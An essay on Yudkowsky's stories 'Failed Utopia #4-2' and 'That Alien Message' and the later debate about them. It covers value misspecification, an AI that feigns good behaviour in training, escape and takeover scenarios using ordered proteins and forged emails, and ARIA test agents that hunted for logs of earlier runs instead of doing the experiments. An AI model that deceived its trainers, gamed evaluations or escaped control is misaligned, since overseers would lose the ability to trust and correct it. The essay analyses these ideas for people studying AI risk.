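*That Alien Message* is about how much a superior mind could work out. In *Failed Utopia #4-2*, posted on 21 January 2009, Yudkowsky takes such a mind's abilities for granted and imagines that its goals are slightly wrong. Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell, where he falls too slowly when he tries to sit up. His scars have faded, and a fingertip he lost to a knife has grown back. A weeping woman is with him, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, including his wife. When he tells her he is happily married, she replies, "Not anymore."

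A withered figure appears and tells Stephen a fable. A fool who was almost wise found a lamp with an infant genie inside and decided to raise it himself. He wished for people to be happy, because he thought happiness covered everything else they could wish for. When the young genie asked about drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, he made it never want to lie, arrange people's lives or tamper with their minds. He took 107 precautions in all. The genie then grew up sooner than he expected, in about three hours. The woman explains that the genie is a self-improving AI.

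The AI has stopped Stephen's body from ageing and made lethal violence impossible. It has concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, and that it could not fix this without altering their minds. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created new partners for both. The weeping woman is five minutes old and is one of the verthandi, the partners created for the men. The AI expects people to be considerably happier in about a week. Stephen's wife Helen and daughter Lisa are safe, but the men will need decades to develop the technology to reach them.

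Stephen asks the AI to die. One of the precautions requires it to end itself once 90% of humanity has asked for its death, and the count stands at 89.8%. Moments later it vanishes. The rule doesn't require it to undo its work, so the new world stays as it is. Stephen walks outside, sees the Earth as a blue spark in the sky, and vomits on the grass.

### One goal and a list of prohibitions

From the plans that break none of its 107 rules, the AI picks the one that produces the most total happiness. Something people value affects the choice only if it adds to happiness or appears in a rule. For example, a marriage and the promises made in it count only to the extent that they make people happy.

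Suppose the programmer writes just two rules, against lying and against tampering with minds, and the AI has three plans to choose from. The happiness scores are invented.

| Plan | Happiness | Rule broken | Marriages that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewire everyone's brain for contentment | 100 | No tampering with minds | All |
| Separate the sexes and create new partners | 90 | None | None |
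| Cure ageing and leave couples together | 85 | None | All |

The second rule excludes the rewiring, so the AI separates the sexes. It breaks up every marriage to gain five points of happiness, and would do so for a hundredth of a point. A third rule against breaking up marriages would make it choose the last plan. But a real AI would have an enormous number of other plans, and one of them would probably score above 85 without breaking a rule, perhaps by leaving couples together and replacing their friends with more agreeable ones. Some commenters proposed rules 108, 109 and 110, which amused another of Yudkowsky's readers.

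When LessWrong reran the story in 2013, a reader asked why an AI that could predict every argument had not foreseen and avoided the 90% that triggered the shutdown rule. Someone replied that the rule was probably just an instruction to stop when the condition was met, with no value attached to stopping. That doesn't fully explain it, because an AI that wants people to be as happy as possible would normally want to keep running so it could make them happier. Some other precaution must be preventing it from protecting itself. If the programmer had instead made the AI place a high value on dying on request, it might have set out to be hated, and one reader suggested that it had.

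Yudkowsky had described a worse version of the same problem in an earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Its Outcome Pump, an imaginary device, keeps resetting time until events score well on a function its user has defined. If your mother is trapped in a burning building and you ask for her to be far from its centre, the device may hurl her out. It has a Regret Button, and any future in which you press it scores terribly. But as you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you, and this outcome scores very well because you never pressed it.

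A threshold lower than 90% would not have saved Stephen's marriage either, because people could object only after they found out what the AI had done.

### The essays around the story

The story belongs to Fun Theory, Yudkowsky's series of essays on what a good future would contain. The day before, in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, he had argued against "catgirls", his word for made-to-order romantic partners with no consciousness. Love involves two minds that each care what happens in the other, and he thought replacing one with a sexbot would remove the most complicated pleasure people have. He also thought men and women are badly matched, because evolution did not shape either sex to make the other happy. He imagined men and women retreating with their catgirls and catboys to opposite sides of the galaxy, which struck him as "kind of sad".

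In the story, Yudkowsky makes the objection harder to state, because the verthandi are conscious. Stephen could love one, and she could love him back. But the AI has still wronged him by taking him, without his consent, from the people he already loved. Yudkowsky suggested in the essay that a few psychological nudges to both sexes might solve most of the problem while keeping them together. The AI cannot use this milder remedy because the fool forbade it to touch minds, which was one of his most sensible precautions.

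In *Eutopia is Scary*, another essay in the series, Yudkowsky argued that a truly better future would shock us, much as the present would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin. Although he added that shocking people doesn't prove you right, his argument implies that Stephen's horror is only weak evidence that the new world is bad.

### Readers who would take the deal

Many readers did not think the story's world was bad. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read about. Another asked people to choose between that world and the living standards of 2009 continued forever, including old age, death and poverty. Yudkowsky was taken aback and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected that the same readers would have attacked this one if he had called it successful. A reader asked how much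 evidence he would need to give up that suspicion and conclude that he had been wrong.

Yudkowsky conceded that he would probably press a button that swapped our world for Stephen's, because people are dying now and the swap would allow more time to build a better AI. He also said he didn't mean the scenario to be likely, since most programmers this foolish would get everyone killed. When a reader proposed "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could be, he liked the word. So the utopia fails by comparison with what the AI could have done, and the readers who preferred it to the world of 2009 were not really disagreeing with him.

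Commenters disagreed on the harder question of whether later happiness would vindicate the AI. One pointed out that everyone would be deliriously happy two weeks later, and asked what Stephen would think after a year or a decade. Someone replied that he would think like a wirehead, a person whose brain's pleasure centres are stimulated directly. Another reader was most frightened that the men and women would eventually be able to reunite but would no longer want to. Others didn't find that horrifying. One of them said that people from the twelfth century might pity us too, and we would not care.

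I think Stephen's later approval would be weak evidence that the AI chose well, because an AI that can make people content with almost any arrangement will get their approval whether it chose well or badly. Ordinary changes of heart are better evidence, since nobody has designed the person's surroundings to produce them. One commenter made the related point that we often value love, and the happiness of the person we love, above our own happiness. Stephen could be happier on Mars and still have lost something he cared about more.

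When the story was rerun in 2013, a reader made a different criticism, saying Yudkowsky seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, everybody is heterosexual, and men have no use for women except romance. The reader wrote that even a five-year-old boy would ask about his friends who are girls, but neither Stephen nor the AI mentions friends or colleagues. Defenders answered that the story covers perhaps ten minutes of a man's shock and grief, and that the AI is supposed to have got things wrong. It would be odd to read its opinions as Yudkowsky's.

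That is a fair defence of the AI's part, but it works less well for Stephen's. The AI tells him he won't see his daughter for a long time, and he never mentions her again. His protests are all about Helen. Readers noticed this in 2009. One woman wrote that she would still miss her father decades later, whatever partner the AI gave her. Yudkowsky, who had written the story in one night, said it wasn't clear what had happened to people who weren't heterosexual and suggested that they might be on a moon somewhere.

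### The genie that understands

A reader started a long argument in the 2009 comments by inviting Yudkowsky to spoil a wish for a future that would not make the reader, if fully informed about it, regret the wish. One commenter answered that the genie would remove the reader's capacity for regret, and another said that squashing the reader would be easier.

The commenter Will Newsome thought no realistic AI would behave like this, because even the literal meaning of an English sentence depends on a lot of context, and there is no natural boundary between working out that meaning and working out what the speaker obviously wants. Programmers would have to make a special effort to build an AI that worked out only the literal meaning. Another commenter pointed out that we already have a literal genie in the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer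 can run. Programs have to be so long and exact because the compiler doesn't infer what the programmer wants.

Newsome's argument is strong against an AI that squashes people because it has misread a request, but it doesn't apply to Stephen's AI, which has misread nothing. When Stephen protests, the AI says it can already predict his arguments and knows how people would have wanted the fool to program it, "but I was not programmed to care." The fool deliberately left objections like Stephen's off the list because he knew that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy.

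The same confusion came up again years later, when the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that an AI which took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world ever to become powerful. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that Yudkowsky expects the AI to fully understand its programmers' protests. It would know that they now regarded the goal as a mistake, but this would not change what it did.

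Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, summed this up in 2013 as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that the AI's understanding comes too late, because programmers must write the first version, the seed, before they have a superintelligence to consult. The goal they give the seed, including their misunderstandings, determines how it improves itself. The finished AI could work out what they should have written, but it would adopt that goal only if the seed had given it a reason to. Bensinger assumed that programmers write an AI's goals by hand. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of text and then on examples of good behaviour, so it is less clear how his argument applies.

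### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) more optimistic. His claim was about a step between understanding human values and caring about them, which is to produce an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. Understanding alone does not provide such a function, because an AI might understand our values and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett did not accuse Yudkowsky and his colleagues of having thought that AI would fail to understand human values.

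Barnett thought MIRI had expected this step to be hard too. One of his examples was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Developers could soon ask a model like it whether an outcome was good and use the answers as a rough value function. Barnett agreed that this would not make an AI care about the answers.

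Yudkowsky replied in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting anything into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise. A year later he still held his view but regretted his careless wording. He restated his point as being that people on LessWrong around 2015 had commonly expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme, and that language models usually don't treat instructions that way.

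In the same thread under Barnett's post, Bensinger explained why caring might be harder to produce than knowing. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because mistakes about chemistry or psychology lead to failed predictions, but an AI with bad values can predict just as well as one with good values. Another commenter objected that training can penalize bad values too. If developers reward good conduct in half of the training examples, a model with the wrong preferences loses reward just as surely as one with the wrong facts.

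In reply, Bensinger imagined an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, but believes that pleasing its trainers will help. It behaves as well in training as an AI with the intended values, so training doesn't select against it. The commenter was unconvinced, because feedback becomes more detailed and catches finer mistakes as training goes on, and the developers control all of it. I think they really disagree about how much good behaviour reveals about an AI's motives, and that question matters more than what MIRI believed in 2008.

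*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, gives another reason to doubt that Stephen's AI is a good model of current ones. The optimist describes language models as "a statistical mirror of human common sense", unlike a machine that searches every possible plan for the highest score. The optimist adds that when they stop imitating people, for instance by repeating one phrase over and over, they also stop being useful. The pessimist takes the repetition as a sign of how strangely such systems can fail.

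Barnett's point would have helped the fool a little. The fool's precautions against drugs and lies came from questions the young genie had asked him. A young genie with GPT-4's grasp of human values could have warned him that people would hate being separated from their families, and he could have added a rule. But he would still have needed someone to think of each bad plan in time.

### Writing rules or learning values

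The fool could also have tried to do without a list. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, called it implausible that programmers could write out everything they intend in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It compared the problem to recognising cats in pictures. A rule that picks out cats is extremely hard to write, but programmers can build a system that learns to recognise them from examples, and an AI might learn people's values from examples too. Soares similarly said in his talk that the better the learning method, the less precisely programmers have to spell out what they want.

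An AI trained this way could learn that people value keeping their promises and choosing their own lives. If it had acted on those values, it would have left Stephen on Earth, even if nobody had thought to forbid moving him.

The agenda warned, though, that an AI clever enough to work out the goals its builders intended will not necessarily pursue them, and that the builders must find a way to make it do so. Stephen's AI broke up his marriage even though it could have explained the value of a promise better than the fool could.

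## How the alien-message argument was used and tested, 2009 to 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the picture behind *That Alien Message* in March 2023, in an article for TIME that called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He told readers to imagine a hostile AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", rather than as a bookish thinker sending nasty emails. This civilization would start out confined to computers, in a world of creatures it finds slow and stupid. He expected it to get out quickly, because laboratories will make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, so an AI with only an internet connection could start building things in the physical world.

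In the article, the picture supports the premises that a superintelligence would not stay confined and that humanity would lose to it. Neither premise requires an AI to work out physics from a few frames of video, since an AI that orders proteins by email can learn its biology from textbooks.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to extinction risk from AI, uses a more modest version. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. It uses this comparison to support the premise that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by inventing better technology, and argues separately that a superintelligence would have a motive to do so.

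At that speed, a mind would do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific progress, but concedes that experiments would slow the scientists down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It answers that fast thinkers would work like the designers of space probes, who plan and simulate carefully because real tests are slow and expensive. They would also favour tiny machines and engineered microbes, which can run experiments quickly. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows how much of the delay these methods would remove.

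LessWrong readers discussing *The Problem* noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used much the same image of a fast civilisation to describe the good that AI could do. A contributor to the text replied that MIRI had been using the image for more than fifteen years and wanted to tell a different story with it. The image suits both stories because it describes the civilisation's abilities and leaves its goals open.

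### The 2024 film and the computing objection

The YouTube channel Rational Animations released its film of *That Alien Message* in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script. Frost's adaptation kept the flickering stars but slowed the humans down. In the film, a million human years pass in about three hours of the aliens' time, a ratio of roughly three billion to one instead of the story's 60 billion to one.

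Frost also adds details about how the humans escape. The aliens connect humanity to their internet, although the humans can still send only one bit a second. They read the alien physicists' research and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. Then they send a few emails that appear to come from one alien to another, and the aliens unknowingly make proteins that assemble into self-replicating machines.

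By this time the humans have received one frame every ten years for a million years. That is 100,000 frames, equivalent to 167 minutes of video or about 50 gigabytes, in addition to everything they have read online. They work out the aliens' physics from four frames, but they need far more data to take over.

A commenter on the EA Forum called the film "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk". The commenter argued that the humans in the film have an entire universe to compute with and can run physical experiments for thousands of years, whereas an AI has only the computing power that people give it. Humanity would have more computing power than the AI until the AI had taken over part of the world, and getting that far is a large part of the difficulty.

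The commenter is right about the amount of computing. The humans' universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer, so the aliens supplied the hardware, as an AI's makers do. But the aliens supplied an absurd amount and never checked what it was doing, whereas a company that trains an AI pays for its processors and can count them. The point about experiments is weaker, because the humans experiment on their own universe and can't learn directly from that how the aliens' universe works.

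The same commenter made fun of a passage in which the humans infer from the video that the aliens probably evolved asexually, arguing that too many different creatures could touch a rock to support that inference. The commenter also pointed out that the aliens have never met anyone like humanity before, whereas many weaker AIs will precede a superintelligence, and some will probably cause trouble. In a closer analogy, the commenter suggested, the aliens' first message would warn that the last people they contacted got someone killed and that the aliens were now watching everything.

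Nobody in the thread answered the point about computing. One person replied that differences alone don't make an analogy bad, and that people shouldn't reason by picking the story most like the present and assuming it will happen again. Instead, they said, stories can help people build a general model, which should then work in situations unlike any of the stories. Another person agreed that the analogy was poor but found it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AIs with bad goals would threaten everyone.

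The question of weaker AIs came up again in the comments on *The Problem*. A critic who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35% objected that the text left out a period in which AIs are roughly as capable as people. If that period lasted several years, researchers could study how such AIs go wrong and use them for safety work. One commenter thought a three-year period would make takeover about three times less likely.

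A defender of MIRI's position replied with an analogy. If you raise a dragon in your city, it will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. What you learned from the baby dragon then has to be right the first time. The argument is sound on that point, but a decade gives you much more time to learn about dragons, and the critic's lower estimate depends on that extra time.

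### Pendulums and invented messages

The story also claims that a good enough mind needs very little data, and tests of this claim began early. In 2009 Less Wrong readers discussed a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University that looked for laws in recordings of moving objects such as swinging pendulums. It generated formulas, kept the ones that best fitted the motion, and varied them to produce better ones. It found expressions for conserved quantities such as energy without being given any physics.

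Schmidt and Lipson had done some of the hardest work for the program, though, by giving it measurements of position and speed instead of raw pixels, along with a stock of mathematical operations to combine. It therefore didn't need bridge rules to interpret camera images. Every swing of a pendulum also provides evidence of the law governing it, whereas a falling apple provides none that would favour Einstein over Newton.

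A LessWrong contest in 2022 was closer to the story. Its organiser invented an alien message and challenged readers to decode it. Such a contest can show how much structure people find in a message without a key. But the sender is a human with an ordinary computer, so contestants can try the number formats and programs such a person would probably use. The humans in the story know nothing about the sender.

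### Models that have never heard of Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. In an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, he suggested training an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said an AI that could do this would count as artificial general intelligence, in remarks quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

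The test needs a historical-cutoff model, a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen year. Michael Hla trained one called GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further in physics. Hla gives this version evidence that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to work out why the old theory fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

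GPT-1900 had a good deal of help. Someone who knew the later physics chose the evidence, whereas physicists in 1900 had to notice which of their many puzzles mattered. Modern ideas may also have entered through the training, because GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report this detail in *A Language Model from 1913*, and they tried much harder to keep modern ideas out of their own model.

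Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. When they taught it to answer questions, they allowed only answers made from the words of a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues asked about 1,744 historical events, 576 of which happened before the cutoff. The version with the most instruction training gave the right year and some further correct information for 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The model gave almost no correct information about later events, but it didn't give much about earlier ones either. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about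 the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library catalogue can date every volume of a series by the year the series began.

Luo and colleagues did not ask TypewriterLM to discover anything, and it would be poorly suited to the task. On the harder of two sets of grade-school science questions, it scored 27.9%, not much better than guessing among four answers, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence about what a stronger model could do.

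Building a stronger model is difficult because old text is limited and a larger collection is harder to clean. The model in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026) has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text. It answers more questions than TypewriterLM, but Luo and colleagues report that it could also name the American president of 1936. Its cutoff is also nineteen years too late for Hassabis's test.

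None of these models learns from as little data as *That Alien Message* describes. At about four characters per token, TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are about 200 gigabytes, equal to roughly 400,000 of the story's half-megabyte frames. If such a model did discover relativity, that would be extraordinary, but it would show only that a machine can invent a great theory from a library, which Einstein also had.

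### Invented worlds with hidden laws

The laws of a newly invented world cannot be in a model's training data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency used this idea in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, published in June 2026. The agency built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five hidden rules quite unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments.

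ARIA's system, Albert, uses a language model in several roles. One role is to propose hypotheses and experiments, another is to choose which to try, and a third is to run the experiment. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until Albert submits its theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules were not found by any model. Scores rose sharply over the six months before the test, and newer models have come out since.

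The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world, counted only the best run, and did not penalise wrong rules. Even so, the results are fairly good evidence that language models can find laws they have never read about. They are much weaker evidence that the models can do this with little data, because Albert could keep making observations without any penalty.

In a separate test, ARIA did lower Albert's score for each experiment. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material. ARIA ran every model 50 times in each of several set-ups. Letting the models write their own programs or remember good strategies helped surprisingly little. This test comes closer to measuring how well a model uses scarce data, but the task is to find a good recipe, not a law of nature.

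In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments themselves, until ARIA blocked access. The humans in the 2024 film do much the same when they read the alien physicists' research. The AI agents that entered outside computer systems during 2026 did not rely on deducing much from little data either.

### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the way current AI learns is poorly suited to discovering general relativity. He points out that Einstein had very few observations to explain, so a program that improves its theories by reducing their errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which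 astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.

Zahavy agrees with Yudkowsky that Einstein got to general relativity without needing much data. But Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner finds theories by searching for short descriptions of what it has seen, and Zahavy denies that anything like this explains what Einstein did. The finished theory is elegant, but Einstein first went through more complicated equations, several of them wrong. Zahavy thinks that a machine looking for compact descriptions might have kept Newton's theory and proposed an extra planet.

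This objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, the ideal behind Yudkowsky's claim, because it includes every computable hypothesis from the start and never has to invent one. A real machine can't do that, so it needs some way to come up with the right theory before comparing that theory with others. Zahavy's argument is about this step.

Zahavy credits language models with induction, which finds patterns in data, and increasingly with deduction, which draws conclusions from premises. He says they lack a kind of abduction, the invention of an explanation. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

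Zahavy's example is Einstein's realisation in 1907 that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This led Einstein to the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy believes Einstein got there by imagining the physical experience, and that an AI would need a simulated world in which it could act, perhaps by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happened inside.

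Einstein had published the equivalence principle well before 1911, the cutoff in Hassabis's test, so a model trained on all the physics known that year would start with the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach. The remaining work was largely to find the right mathematics. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations, then abandoned them because they wrongly thought they did not reduce to Newton's law. Zahavy expects that a modern language model could plausibly reach the final equations if given Einstein's assumptions. A model could therefore pass Hassabis's test without disproving Zahavy's claim. A 1906 cutoff would test that claim too, because the model would have to find the equivalence principle itself.

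Zahavy's history is good, but it doesn't prove that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. One person's discovery can't show that physical imagination is the only way to make it, and text is full of descriptions of falling. Zahavy later said that he might be wrong and that scaling up current systems might be enough.

ARIA's results count against a broad reading of his claim, since its models found rules they had never read about. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples. Zahavy cites the puzzles as a test of abduction from sparse data, but he says they leave out physical imagination. They are still one of the better tests of learning from a few examples, although a language model has had an enormous amount of training before it attempts them.

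In 2026 AI systems also proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. This supports the part of *That Alien Message* in which mathematicians develop the mathematics physicists will need before anyone has observed a use for it. The proofs required no observations, so they don't test the story's claim about inference from little data.

### Arguing from stories

In 2007, a year before *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote an essay against generalising from fictional evidence. He objected to people citing *The Terminator* in discussions of AI as if its events had happened. A forecaster should spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill in the details, and every added detail makes the whole less probable. He therefore thought that no story could be a serious attempt at forecasting, however careful its author.

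Critics have since made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky. In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize published an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. They wrote that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is one, and that one of the book's three parts is a story about an invented AI named Sable. In the chapter on why AIs would have alien motives, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 about a made-up company, but found practically no research on real AI systems. Neil Chilson, reviewing the book for *Reason* magazine, also objected to its reliance on stories.

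Barnett and colleagues' deeper objection is that the theory behind the stories makes no predictions that anyone can check on today's AIs. They compare the suggestion that a friendly chatbot is hiding murderous goals to the suggestion that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Either could be true, but they would not believe it without evidence.

S.K., who reposted the essay on LessWrong with replies inserted, answered that the book's arguments fit into a few sentences without the parables. S.K. considered Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate habit that makes the arguments look worse than they are. Barnett and colleagues had also pointed out that people rarely, if ever, catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replied that no current AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI would gain nothing by destroying humanity now. That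 reply is fair, but it also means good behaviour today can't count much against the theory, which is close to the critics' complaint.

A story can be useful without being evidence that anything is likely. It can show that an outcome is possible, if its steps would also work outside the story, or it can expose assumptions that people didn't know they were making. *That Alien Message* exposes assumptions well. Many people picture a superintelligence as one clever person at a keyboard, and they assume that a clever person could learn nearly everything there is to learn from a given set of data. The story doesn't show how much more there is to learn, which would take a calculation or a test.

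The dragons that Yudkowsky and Soares use in the book's online material can be judged in the same way. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. But the argument doesn't depend on dragons, because safety methods that work on an AI too weak to take over the world may fail on one that could. Barnett and colleagues answer this version with a comparison to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time at a similar level of power, when people can still find and correct their faults.
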